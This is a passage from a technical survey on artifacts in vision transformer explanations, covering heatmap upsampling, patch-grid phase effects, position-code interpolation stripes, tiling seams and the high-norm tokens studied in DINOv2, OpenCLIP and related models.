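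*NAF* (2025) depends even less on the network, because it computes its upsampling weights from the photograph alone. For the same picture, it would give two networks with the same grid identical upsampling weights, even if one were untrained. The outlines in the enlarged map are therefore poor evidence of what either network learned, for much the same reason as the outlines that Guided Backprop produces for random networks.

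Horikawa and colleagues' upsampler separates the two sources of detail by interpolating the coarse features and then adding a learned correction guided by the photograph. The correction was nearly flat inside objects and backgrounds and strongest along contours and fine repeated structures. At the lowest spatial frequencies, the correction had at most about a hundredth of the power of the interpolated features. They state that detail missing from the coarse features "has to come from the image".

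Edges within the image can also cause upsampling errors. Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2026) report in *PixelUp* that JAFAR, NAF and a similar method leak texture across boundaries, especially where an object resembles its background. They based this on selected examples and were promoting a competing method. Their upsampler uses a second pretrained network as a guide, which may give cleaner object boundaries, but those boundaries reflect what the second network has learned.

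Couairon and colleagues tested JAFAR on Grad-CAM maps, using 2,000 images that a ViT had classified correctly. It scored 73.3 on a combined measure of quality, compared with 61.7 for bilinear interpolation. Maps score higher on this measure when they highlight fewer pixels, preserve the network's confidence when it is shown only the highlighted area, and stay similar when recomputed on the masked image. Most of JAFAR's lead comes from highlighting fewer pixels. Substituting JAFAR's figure for that component would raise the bilinear score to about 72.

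Showing the network only the highlighted area raised its confidence for 30.9% of images when JAFAR enlarged the heatmap, compared with 18.5% for bilinear interpolation. This more favourable result could mean that JAFAR found the relevant pixels more accurately. It could also mean that cutting along an object's outline produces a cleaner picture of the object, regardless of which parts the network originally used.

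Guided upsampling is more clearly useful for tasks such as labelling every pixel, where the goal is to follow object boundaries, but the benefit varies even there. In Horikawa and colleagues' tests across seven networks, JAFAR scored 2.6 points higher than bilinear interpolation on everyday photographs but 0.2 points lower on street scenes.

*vividRGB* (2026) runs the network again on enlarged crops, so the network computes the extra detail itself instead of having it estimated from existing features. However, the network may behave differently on enlarged input. When Couairon and colleagues enlarged whole images eightfold before running a network, its pixel-labelling score on everyday photographs was 56.9, compared with 80.7 for bilinear enlargement of the ordinary features.

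## Patch grids, position codes and image tiles

Enlarging a vision transformer's input image, unlike enlarging its finished heatmap, changes how the model divides the image into patches. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 input gives 196 tokens and a 448 by 448 input gives 784, so an object that filled one patch now covers four. Shifting the image by a few pixels, which a person would hardly notice, also changes which pixels share a patch. Either change can alter the heatmap even though the scene is the same.

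### Where the patch boundaries fall

Suppose a bird's eye fills a 16 by 16 pixel square that lines up exactly with one patch. If the photograph moves right and down by the same few pixels, the eye spreads over four patches:

| Shift in each direction, in pixels | Share of the eye in each patch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 56%, 19%, 19%, 6% |
| 8 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 12 | 6%, 19%, 19%, 56% |
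| 16 | 100%, in a different patch |

The patch-grid phase is where the patch boundaries fall relative to the image content. For patches of side *P*, it is a pair of horizontal and vertical offsets, each between 0 and *P* − 1, so 16-pixel patches have 256 possible phases. Shifting the image by exactly 16 pixels restores the original phase but moves its content to tokens with different position codes.

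The patch boundaries also leave a pattern in gradient maps. The projection that turns patches into tokens is a strided convolution whose windows never overlap. Let *E* be the weight that connects pixel (*u*, *v*) of a patch to entry *k* of its token, and let *g* be the gradient of the class score *S* with respect to that entry in token *j*. For one colour channel, the gradient at the pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{j,uv}}=\sum_k E_{k,uv}\,g_{jk}$$

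The model applies the same weights *E* to every patch, so neighbouring tokens with similar gradients produce a repeating pattern, as the 2 by 2 filter did earlier. Where the token gradients differ, the map can change abruptly at the boundary between patches. These repeats and abrupt changes probably explain the patch-shaped patterns that Muzellec and colleagues found in ViT gradients.

### Averaging predictions over shifted grids

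Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, studied how phase affects models that make a prediction for every pixel. The method runs a trained model four times, with the patch grid shifted by half a patch to the side, half a patch down, both or neither. A pixel on a patch boundary in one run therefore lies near the middle of a patch in another. To shift the grid, the method pads the picture with reflected pixels and crops it. It then moves each output back to the original coordinates and averages the scores at each pixel.

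The method needs no retraining, and it improved the main score in every setting:

| Task | Model | Measure | One phase | Four phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling street scenes, after training on a video game | DINOv3 | Overlap, % | 51.94 | 52.76 |
| Labelling varied scenes | DINOv3 | Overlap, % | 48.82 | 49.58 |
| Labelling varied scenes | DINOv2 | Overlap, % | 43.77 | 45.16 |
| Estimating depth indoors | DINOv3 | Error (lower is better) | 0.651 | 0.628 |
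| Matching points between pictures | DINOv3 | Accuracy, % | 39.02 | 39.98 |
| Matching points between pictures | DINOv2 | Accuracy, % | 24.43 | 28.18 |

The averaging has to come after the model has processed each grid. When Ercan averaged the patch tokens before they entered the transformer, the first score in the table fell from 51.94% to 44.48%.

Averaging several predictions often helps regardless of why they differ, so these gains alone do not show that phase was the problem. A comparison on Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes, partly addresses this. One run scored 52.90%, four runs with generic whole-pixel shifts scored 53.22%, and four runs at the evenly spaced phases scored 53.53%. Generic shifts therefore gave about half of the gain. Four runs with random shifts smaller than a patch, which also change the phase, scored only 53.00%. Spacing the phases evenly may matter, but differences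 this small on one dataset are weak evidence for it.

Phase should matter most at object edges, where one patch can contain two classes. Within 5 pixels of an edge, the DINOv3 score rose from 30.65% to 31.62%. This gain of 0.97 points is only slightly larger than the overall gain of 0.82 points, but about twice as large relative to each starting score.

The improvement costs time. Four phases took 87.5 milliseconds per image instead of 20.8, and sixteen took 347 milliseconds for another 0.05 points.

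These scores measure how much averaging helps, not how many pixels change their label when the grid moves. The only direct measure of change is the variance of the features used to match points, which was 0.000082 for DINOv3 and 0.000140 for DINOv2. DINOv2 also gained more from averaging on the matching task. Without a reference value, such as the variance between different objects, these variances do not show whether the change is large. The experiments did not cover saliency maps.

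### Removing the grid from a gradient map

Averaging over shifts can also be applied to explanations. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, first split a ViT's gradient into two parts. Many ViT layers multiply their input by weights that themselves depend on the input, as attention does. In one dimension, such a layer computes *f*(*x*) = *a*(*x*)*x*, and the product rule gives

$$f'(x)=a(x)+a'(x)\,x$$

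The first term is the weight that the layer applied to this input. The second reflects how the weight changes with the input, and it can dominate the gradient even when the weight hardly varies. If *a*(*x*) = 1 + 0.01 sin(100*x*), the weight always lies between 0.99 and 1.01, but near *x* = 2 the second term swings between about −2 and 2.

DAVE keeps only the first term by treating the attention weights, normalisation factors and activation gates as constants during the backward pass. This removes unstable detail but leaves the grid, because the patch projection is itself one of the weights the model applies. Attention can add further patterns that stay in the same place across images.

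To suppress these patterns, DAVE repeats the calculation on 50 altered copies of the image. It rotates the copies by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to a tenth of the image's width and height, adds noise, and flips about half of them. It then reverses the flip, rotation and shift on each resulting map and averages the maps. The patch grid does not move with the picture, so reversing these changes puts the grid in a different place each time, and averaging blurs it. Patterns that follow the image content line up and remain. DAVE then multiplies the average by the original image.

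Wróbel and colleagues tested the maps in two ways. In the mosaic test, they joined four pictures of different classes into a 2 by 2 square and measured how much of the highlighting for one class fell in that class's quarter. Chance would put 25% there. In the box test, they measured how much of the highlighting fell inside a human-drawn box around the object.

| Model | Mosaic: DAVE (%) | Mosaic: best other method (%) | Box: DAVE (%) | Box: best other method (%) |
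|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.2 | 58.4 | 78.6 | 80.8 |
| DeiT-B | 63.5 | 55.5 | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| DeiT-III-B | 65.8 | 53.8 | 82.4 | 81.9 |
| DINO-B | 51.3 | 50.0 | 83.4 | 82.3 |

The mosaic results are more informative because large boxes make the box test easy. Gradient-times-input scored only 30% to 33% on the mosaics but 55% to 70% on the boxes.

Neither test measures the patch grid. The evidence that DAVE removes it comes mainly from example maps, in which SmoothGrad and several other methods show the grid and DAVE does not. A comparison of two B-cos networks, whose design lets their weights serve as explanations, offers indirect support. DAVE raised the mosaic score from 79.7% to 84.0% for the network that cuts the image directly into patches, but only from 87.7% to 88.4% for the one that begins with convolutional layers. The larger gain for the first network is consistent with patch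 cutting having caused some of the errors, although the second network also had less room to improve.

The final multiplication brings back the weaknesses of gradient-times-input, such as a score of zero for every zero-valued pixel. The averaging also makes the map describe the model's typical behaviour over many slightly different pictures, so it can hide the fact that a prediction depends on how this particular picture lines up with the patches.

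### Alignment, shifts and padding in vision-language models

Some predictions do depend on how the image aligns with the patch grid. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to give the size of a 6 by 6 grid of coloured squares. They varied the width of the squares. Qwen3-VL 30B, an open model with 16-pixel patches, was much less accurate when the squares were 48, 64 or 80 pixels wide. These widths are multiples of 16, so every patch lies within a single square. At other widths, some patches contain an edge between two colours.

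In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the tokens can still hold information about edges, contrary to Hu and colleagues' conclusion that cutting the image into patches erases them. Zhang and Li's team froze the image encoder of the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B and trained a simple readout to report the colour of every cell in a 512-pixel grid. When the grid had 32 by 32 cells, each cell filled exactly one patch, and the readout identified every colour correctly, which is enough to work out where the edges are. Yet when the complete model was asked to write out a much easier 12 by 12 grid, it got only 35% of the cells right, compared with 33% by chance.

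The two experiments used different model sizes and tasks, so they do not establish what causes the counting errors. They do suggest that the later stages of the model fail to use information the encoder has kept, and a heatmap of the encoder would not show this failure.

Alignment helped the colour readout, because a colour is easy to read from a token that covers only that colour. It hurt counting, because edges are easier to detect when a token covers two colours. The readout's accuracy peaked at 32 and 48 cells per side, where the cells and patches line up regularly. It dipped at 64, where each patch holds exactly four cells, and was higher on slightly misaligned grids of similar density. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to patch boundaries, which touch every cell in the 64 by 64 grid but miss some cells in the misaligned grids.

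The readouts also made more errors at certain image positions, and these positions stayed the same when the grid size changed. Accuracy was higher near the borders and along the vertical midline for InternVL3.5, and near the corners for Qwen3-VL. The grids had random colours, so their content cannot explain these patterns. An error map averaged over ordinary photographs could contain similar patterns, which a reader might wrongly attribute to where people place objects in a picture.

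Coloured grids are an extreme case because their edges repeat at regular intervals. *SmoothShift* (2026) found that the accuracy of three vision-language models on ordinary images stayed comparatively stable as the pixels shifted.

Larger changes to the input have larger effects. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, tested ten open models released between 2023 and 2025 on 1,000 questions about images. They enlarged each picture, or left it unchanged and placed it on a larger white canvas. The canvas grew in both dimensions or in only one, which made it unusually long or tall. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over several sizes, with the picture centred on the canvas:

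| Model | Canvas larger in both dimensions (%) | Canvas larger in one dimension (%) | Picture enlarged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 71 | 52 | 89 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72 | 57 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87 | 86 | 87 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 87 | 84 | 68 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 67 | 72 | 75 |

Enlarging the canvas in both dimensions did less harm than enlarging it in one for every model except LLaVA-1.5, even though it adds more blank tokens. Schild and de Melo infer that the main problem is the unusual shape, which pushes the position codes outside the range used in training, rather than the blank tokens. Their evidence for this is indirect because they did not change the position codes.

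White space is probably not the main cause either. When the researchers painted everything irrelevant to the question white, all the models they tested did better. This control is imperfect because the paint also removed distracting objects.

Patch-grid phase seems to have played a smaller part. Placing the picture in the top left corner did slightly worse than centring it in most cases. Corner placement preserves the picture's original alignment with the patch grid in models that do not resize their input, so it should have done best if alignment were the main issue.

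The changes also corrected 29% to 49% of the originally wrong answers. Schild and de Melo take this as a sign that many errors come from how the model divides the image rather than from a lack of ability. That inference is too strong without a comparison to chance, because some of the questions have only two possible answers, and anything that flips a wrong answer to one of those questions corrects it.

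### Position codes and the stripes in DINOv2

Many vision transformers learn one position code for each place in the patch grid, which ties the codes to one input size. With DINOv2's 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel input gives 16 by 16 tokens and a 518-pixel input gives 37 by 37. A model with 256 learned codes would need 1,369 for the larger input. The software therefore resizes the grid of codes by interpolation, as if it were a small image with one channel for each number in a code.

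Changing the resolution also changes how an attention map looks. If [CLS] divided its attention evenly among the patches, each would receive about 0.0039 at 224 pixels and 0.0007 at 518. A brightness threshold chosen at one resolution will therefore not select the same regions at the other.

Shrinking the grid of position codes can cause aliasing, just as shrinking a photograph can. During training, the original DINOv2 implementation used bicubic interpolation without antialiasing to shrink the 16 by 16 grid to 7 by 7, the size needed for a 98-pixel input. By the resizing formula given earlier, the seven new columns land at positions 0.64, 2.93, 5.21, 7.5, 9.79, 12.07 and 14.36 in the old grid. Each new column blends the four nearest old ones, with most of the weight on the closest.

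Some old columns therefore contribute far more than others. The table adds up each old column's weight over all seven new columns, using the standard bicubic curve with *a* = −0.75. The other eight columns mirror these:

| Old column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 0.34 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.99 | −0.15 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

These weights also determine how much gradient each code receives, because the backward pass goes through the same interpolation. When the model trains on a small input, the codes in column 3 receive a nearly full share of the gradient, while those in column 2 receive almost none. Antialiasing widens the filter, so each column away from the border gets a similar share of about 0.44.

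The effect appeared in DINOv2's high-norm tokens, which have unusually long vectors. A plot of how often these tokens occurred at each grid position had vertical stripes, and at some positions more than 20% of the tokens had a high norm. Someone who saw only this plot might have looked for vertical structures in the training photographs.

To find the cause, the researchers backpropagated a gradient of 1 through the 16-to-7 resize, without using a photograph, and got similar stripes. When they then trained models with antialiasing on, the stripes disappeared from the distribution of high-norm tokens. Together, these results are strong evidence that the interpolation caused the stripes.

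Antialiasing changed where the high-norm tokens appeared but did not eliminate them, so interpolation explains the stripes but not why the tokens exist. The tokens still occurred more often near the border than in the centre. The weight calculation applies to rows as well as columns, so by itself it predicts a lattice and does not explain why the vertical stripes stood out.

### Image tiles

Many pipelines cut large pictures into tiles, process each tile separately and join the results. A tile boundary separates content more completely than a patch boundary. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) points out that inside the image encoder, patches can exchange information by attention only if they are in the same tile. If a tile boundary runs through a dog, the encoder processes the head and the body as parts of two unrelated pictures, and only the language model can connect them.

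Tiling can also feed the same content to a model twice. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes how the InternVL models turn each tile into 256 tokens and add a smaller copy of the whole image as an extra tile. An image cut into six tiles therefore produces 1,792 tokens, 256 of which repeat the other tiles' content at lower resolution.

Including a small copy of the whole image alongside the tiles can affect a model's answers. In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025), a model scored 71.3% on a set of illustrated science questions without tiles, 73.5% with 2 by 2 tiles alone, and 80.2% with 3 by 3 tiles and the small copy. Because the best setup both used more tiles and added the copy, these scores don't isolate the copy's effect. However, 3 by 3 tiles without the copy performed poorly in a test of whether the model invents objects.

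Because of this repetition, a heatmap that shows only the attention on the tiles leaves out whatever the model used from the small copy, and one that adds the attention on both counts every object twice. It is hard to find direct tests of how seams or repeated content change the heatmaps of vision-language models, so the size of either effect remains unclear.

Despite these problems, tiling often improves the answers. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) reports that sending photographs as tiles raised the accuracy of four commercial models by 11 to 14.5 points. Only part of the gain comes from avoiding shrinkage. For photographs that Anthropic's models already received at full size, tiles still added 12.2 points for Claude Haiku and 5.3 for Claude Sonnet. The researchers think this is partly because a small object fills more of each image. A heatmap made from the whole photograph may therefore show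 little about how the same model finds the object in a tile.

Satellite mapping provides clearer measurements of seams. In *OlmoEarth v1.3*, Tseng, Bastani and colleagues (2026) used a vision transformer to compute an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, for each 10-metre square of land. Pixels at the edge of a crop have context on only one side, so neighbouring pixels from different crops can receive different embeddings. The resulting seams were easiest to see over uniform areas such as water, and remained even when crops overlapped considerably. A map of these embeddings could show a straight boundary across a lake where nothing in the water changes.

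To remove these seams, the team changed the attention so that each pixel draws on a 16 by 16 window centred on itself. This left a fainter seam every 20.48 kilometres, where the larger processing windows met. They scored it by comparing how similar neighbouring pixels are across a window edge with how similar they are just inside it, with 1 meaning no seam. Processing an extra 48 pixels on every side and then discarding them raised the score from 0.960 to 0.994, but required computing 9.6% more pixels. A margin of 112 pixels brought no further gain.

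The first repair barely changed accuracy on a crop-mapping benchmark, which was 59.8% with ordinary tiles and 60.4% with the new attention method. Good benchmark results are therefore poor evidence that a map has no seams. The released data also mix embeddings made with and without the margin, because the team built the 2025 embeddings and most of the 2024 ones before adding it. Someone comparing years could mistake a seam that appears in only one of them for a change on the ground.

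*Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (Buglakova, Archit et al., 2025) traced seams in microscopy segmentations to the networks' normalisation layers. These layers subtract an average and divide by a measure of spread, and some calculate both from the current tile. A value of 60 becomes 1 in a tile with an average of 50 and a spread of 10, but −1 in a tile with an average of 80 and a spread of 20. The network can therefore process the same cell differently depending on what else is in its tile. Overlapping the tiles would not fully correct this error, because each tile would still have its own average. The researchers found that BatchRenorm, a different form of normalisation, effectively removed the seams.

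Overlap helps more when the problem is missing context. *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (2026) examined software that detects defects in images of circuit boards. All the tiling methods found 83% to 99% of the defects more than 32 pixels from a tile edge. Without overlap, the software often missed defects that straddled an edge, because each tile contained only part of the defect and the merging step discarded the resulting low-confidence detections.

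Pathologists' slide scans are also too large to process whole. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a system that processes each region at several tile offsets and averages the predictions, much as Phase Marginalization does with patches. This smooths the tile boundaries in the system's tissue maps. It is harder to find a study that shifts the tiles under a pathology heatmap and checks whether the same tissue stays highlighted.

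## High-norm tokens in vision transformers: what they are and how they form

One of the best-known artifacts in vision transformers is a few very bright cells in an attention map, often on empty background. In DINOv2, high-norm tokens cause these bright cells. The stripes in those tokens came from resizing the position embeddings.

### From bright spots to long vectors

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed the problem because an object-finding algorithm called LOST worked well with features from DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, but poorly with those from its successor, DINOv2. DINO's attention maps outline objects cleanly. DINOv2 is good at tasks such as estimating depth, but its attention maps contained isolated bright spots. So did those of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images.

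The researchers found that the affected tokens differed from the others in their norm, or length. For a token *x* with entries *x*ₖ, this is

$$\|x\|=\sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}$$

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" measured the norm of every patch token at the output of DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. Most norms lay between 0 and 100, but a small separate group, absent in DINO, lay far above that range. In DINOv2-g, 2.37% of tokens exceeded a hand-picked cutoff of 150. At that rate, a 518-pixel input with 1,369 patches would contain about 32 high-norm tokens.

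The high-norm tokens began to separate from the rest around layer 15, and they appeared only after the first third of training. Of the six sizes of DINOv2 compared, only the three largest had them.

### What the tokens contain

To find out which parts of an image these tokens came from, Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours. They did this just after the patch projection, before attention could mix in information from elsewhere. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

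$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

High-norm tokens tended to form at patches that closely resembled their neighbours. A patch of clear sky, for example, shows little that the next patch does not, so the model could discard its local details without losing much information.

The researchers then trained linear readouts, or probes, to recover information from individual output tokens. One probe predicted each token's position in the grid. It was right for 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones, and its average error was 0.79 grid cells for normal tokens and 5.09 for high-norm ones. Another probe reconstructed the pixels of the original patch, with an error of 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm ones.

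High-norm tokens did better when the task was to classify the whole image from one token. The researchers picked a normal or high-norm token at random from each image and trained a classifier on it. The table compares the results with those for the [CLS] token:

| Task | Normal token (%) | High-norm token (%) | [CLS] token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
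| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Scenes | 37.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. If they are right, a token from a patch of sky can help identify the aircraft in front of it, and a bright spot on the sky in a heatmap is not evidence that the sky's appearance influenced the output.

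A randomly chosen normal token is a weak comparison because it may also come from the background. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) later tested the smaller DINOv2-L using a token from the centre of the picture, where the object usually is. That token gave 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.5% for a high-norm token. The high-norm token's advantage therefore does not depend on comparing it with empty background.

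### Which claims held in other models

Most of these measurements came from DINOv2-g. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated them on other plain vision transformers and on the multi-stage designs Swin and PVT. In every model, they counted the top 2% of tokens by norm as high-norm. This makes the models easy to compare, but it labels some tokens "high-norm" even in a model that has no separate high-norm group. They used the small version, DINOv2-S, as a contrast because it has no such group.

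| Model | Position accuracy, normal / high-norm (%) | Pixel error, normal / high-norm | ImageNet accuracy, normal / high-norm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT-III-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
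| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

High-norm tokens again outperformed normal ones at classification, by about 10 points or more in the three plain transformers that have a clear excess of long vectors, but by only 1.4 points in DINOv2-S. The link between high-norm tokens and redundant patches also held in those three models but reversed in DINOv2-S.

The loss of local information was less consistent. High-norm tokens were worse than normal tokens for reconstructing pixels in all four plain transformers, but they were clearly worse for predicting position only in the DINOv2 models. In OpenCLIP-B, position predictions from high-norm tokens were exactly right slightly more often than those from normal tokens, although their average error was larger.

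Outside the DINOv2 family, smaller models also have high-norm tokens. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. Darcet and colleagues had already noticed artifacts in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so their claim that only large models are affected was always specific to DINOv2. Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, also reported high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small.

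In DeiT-III Small, however, the boundary between high-norm and ordinary tokens is hard to draw. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that most of the model's norms lay between 200 and 900, with a smooth tail up to about 1,400. A cutoff on that tail just selects the longest vectors. In OpenCLIP-B, the norms formed two separate groups, so a cutoff in the gap between them identifies a distinct kind of token. OpenCLIP-B's norm maps also showed distinct bright spots, while DeiT-III Small's looked noisy.

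*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) concluded that high-norm tokens act as a "texture sink" for background patterns. The paper studied the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms in layer 8 of DINOv2-S, a percentage taken from DINOv2-g. Because DINOv2-S has no separate high-norm group at its output, the paper may have described ordinary tokens with relatively high norms. Its result is therefore weak evidence about the high-norm tokens in larger models.

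#### Bright spots without high norms

Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that patches that receive high attention do not always have high norms. Attention maps and norm maps look nearly identical in DINOv2-g, but in DINOv2-L, some patches received a disproportionate share of attention while having ordinary norms at the output. The researchers call these high-attention tokens and treat them as separate from high-norm tokens.

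The difference in DINOv2-L may come partly from where the norm was measured. Jiang and colleagues found that the highest norms in this model drop in the last layer, so they measured them one layer earlier. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured the norms of the vectors that leave the last layer, but the attention weights in that layer depend on the vectors that enter it. A token could therefore attract attention because of its high norm, then lose that norm before it was measured.

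In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) took 100 photographs and selected the background patches that received more last-layer attention from [CLS] than any patch showing an object. One layer earlier, the tokens for these patches had an average norm of 523, compared with 54 for other background patches. Most of the attention spots in DINOv2-L are therefore probably high-norm tokens, although an average can hide exceptions. A norm map made only from the final output would miss these high-norm tokens.

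Attention spikes also fall on high-norm tokens in some newer systems. *SinkPruner* (2026) shows examples from the image encoders of multimodal models, with most of the spikes in repetitive areas of the image.

#### Swin and PVT

High-norm tokens in Swin and PVT follow different patterns. In Swin, they cluster over coherent parts of the image instead of appearing in isolated spots. They are slightly better than normal tokens for reconstructing pixels and classifying images, but worse for predicting position. In PVT-b2, they are unrelated to redundant patches and worse than normal tokens for classification, but their position can be predicted from them perfectly.

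Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial information. A simpler explanation may be that the longest vector nearly always occurs in the same cell. PVT-b2 ends in a 7 by 7 grid, so the top 2% is about one token per image, and a probe could then score 100% by always predicting that cell. Plotting how often each cell contains the longest vector would test this. A fixed location would suggest an effect of the architecture, perhaps of padding in the convolutions, and would be weak evidence of how the model stores information about the image.

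### The neurons that create the tokens

Each transformer layer applies attention, then processes every token separately with a small network called an MLP. Jiang and colleagues measured the highest patch norm after each step, averaged over 1,000 images. In OpenCLIP-B, which has 12 layers, the norm jumped after the MLP in layer 6, and [CLS] attention became concentrated immediately afterwards. In DINOv2-L, the norm jumped after the MLP in layer 17.

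The researchers then compared the activity of individual neurons, the hidden units of the MLP, at the highest-norm token and at a randomly chosen normal one. Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 of OpenCLIP-B and fewer than 25 in layer 17 of DINOv2-L were consistently very active at the highest-norm token. Maps of these neurons' activity matched the positions of all the high-norm tokens almost perfectly.

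Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons and find them with a simple algorithm. For each of *M* images, it lists the set *O* of positions where the token's norm exceeds a threshold, such as 75 for OpenCLIP-B or 150 for DINOv2-L. It then gives every neuron *n*, up to a chosen layer, a score equal to its average activation *h* at those positions:

$$s_n=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i}h_n(I_i,p)$$

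The neurons with the highest scores are the candidates. The researchers kept 10 for OpenCLIP-B and 45 for DINOv2-L.

A high score shows only that a neuron is active where high-norm tokens occur. To test whether these neurons create the tokens, the researchers copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a new patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The new patch then had a high norm and drew the attention, and the original high-norm tokens disappeared. By choosing several patches, the researchers could arrange the high-norm tokens in a heart shape.

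Randomly chosen neurons did not have this effect, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' high activations, because they add something different to the token. In OpenCLIP-B, register neurons, unlike random ones, have large output weights in a few dimensions of the token.

These experiments show that a bright spot's location can be independent of the patch's content. Consistent with this, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that other tokens can take over the role of the most extreme ones if needed. In ordinary use, the model still tends to place the high norms on redundant patches.

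Moving a high-norm token onto a patch also removes the influence of what the patch shows. A misleading written label placed on an object can change how CLIP classifies it, and this happened in 50.5% of about 1,000 test pictures. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, almost the same as when they covered the text with a plain colour (7.6%). This is stronger evidence than the probes that high-norm tokens lose local information, because it measures the effect on the model's output.

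The high activations are also useful to the model. When the researchers silenced the register neurons in OpenCLIP-B by setting them to zero, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%, a relative loss of about 20%. They then gave each attention head one extra key and value to attend to, using the same vectors for every image:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\;k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

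Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of the ordinary tokens, and *k*′ and *v*′ are the fixed additions. With the neurons still silenced, accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens appeared in any layer. The lost accuracy therefore did not depend on image-specific information.

### Whether the tokens carry information about the image

The success of a fixed key and value seems to conflict with the probes, which could identify aircraft from high-norm tokens. Researchers had already disagreed about whether these tokens carry information about the image. *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) examined high-norm tokens from DINOv2-g in 500 ImageNet photographs. Their average norm was 434.0, compared with 57.6 for normal tokens. Within one image, the angle between two high-norm tokens averaged 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees for any two patch tokens. High-norm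 tokens from different images were only 5.5 degrees apart. *SINDER* concluded that high-norm tokens contain essentially no local or global information about the input.

Their own figures leave room for such information, because a small angle between two very long vectors can still mean a large difference. Two vectors of length 434.0 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length

$$2\times 434.0\times\sin(2.75^\circ)\approx 42$$

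This is almost three quarters of the length of an entire normal token.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, explain how the tokens can look identical and still carry information. They studied the version of DINOv2-g with register tokens, extra input tokens that belong to no patch and take over the high norms from patch tokens. At the second-to-last layer, the register token with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, because a few enormous entries accounted for most of its norm and dominated the similarity.

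For example, suppose the token is (400, 10, −10) for one image and (400, −10, 10) for another. The angle between them is only about 4 degrees, although the last two entries switch signs between the images. A linear probe can still separate the images by subtracting the third entry from the second, which gives 20 for one image and −20 for the other.

Attention does not use these raw vectors either. The model first applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the token's mean *μ*, divides by its standard deviation *σ*, and then applies a learned weight *γ* and offset *β* to each entry:

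$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{x_k-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_k$$

Dividing by *σ* shrinks the whole vector, and a small *γ* for one entry shrinks that entry further. If *γ* is 0.01 for the first entry and 1 for the others, the vectors in the example become roughly proportional to (4, 10, −10) and (4, −10, 10), and the angle between them is now about 148 degrees. This calculation leaves out the offset and the mean, which would be small in a real token with over a thousand entries. In DINOv2-g, Lappe and Giese found that layer normalisation does scale down the enormous entries before attention uses the token. The keys and values are also weighted sums of the entries, and the weights on the few entries that never change can be close to zero.

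Lappe and Giese took these measurements from register tokens rather than the original high-norm patches, so the measurements show only that such tokens can carry image-specific information. The probes by Darcet and colleagues show that the original patches do carry it, since no classifier could identify aircraft from tokens that were the same for every image. The tokens share a direction, as Wang and colleagues found, but Wang and colleagues were wrong to infer from this that the tokens carry no information about the image.

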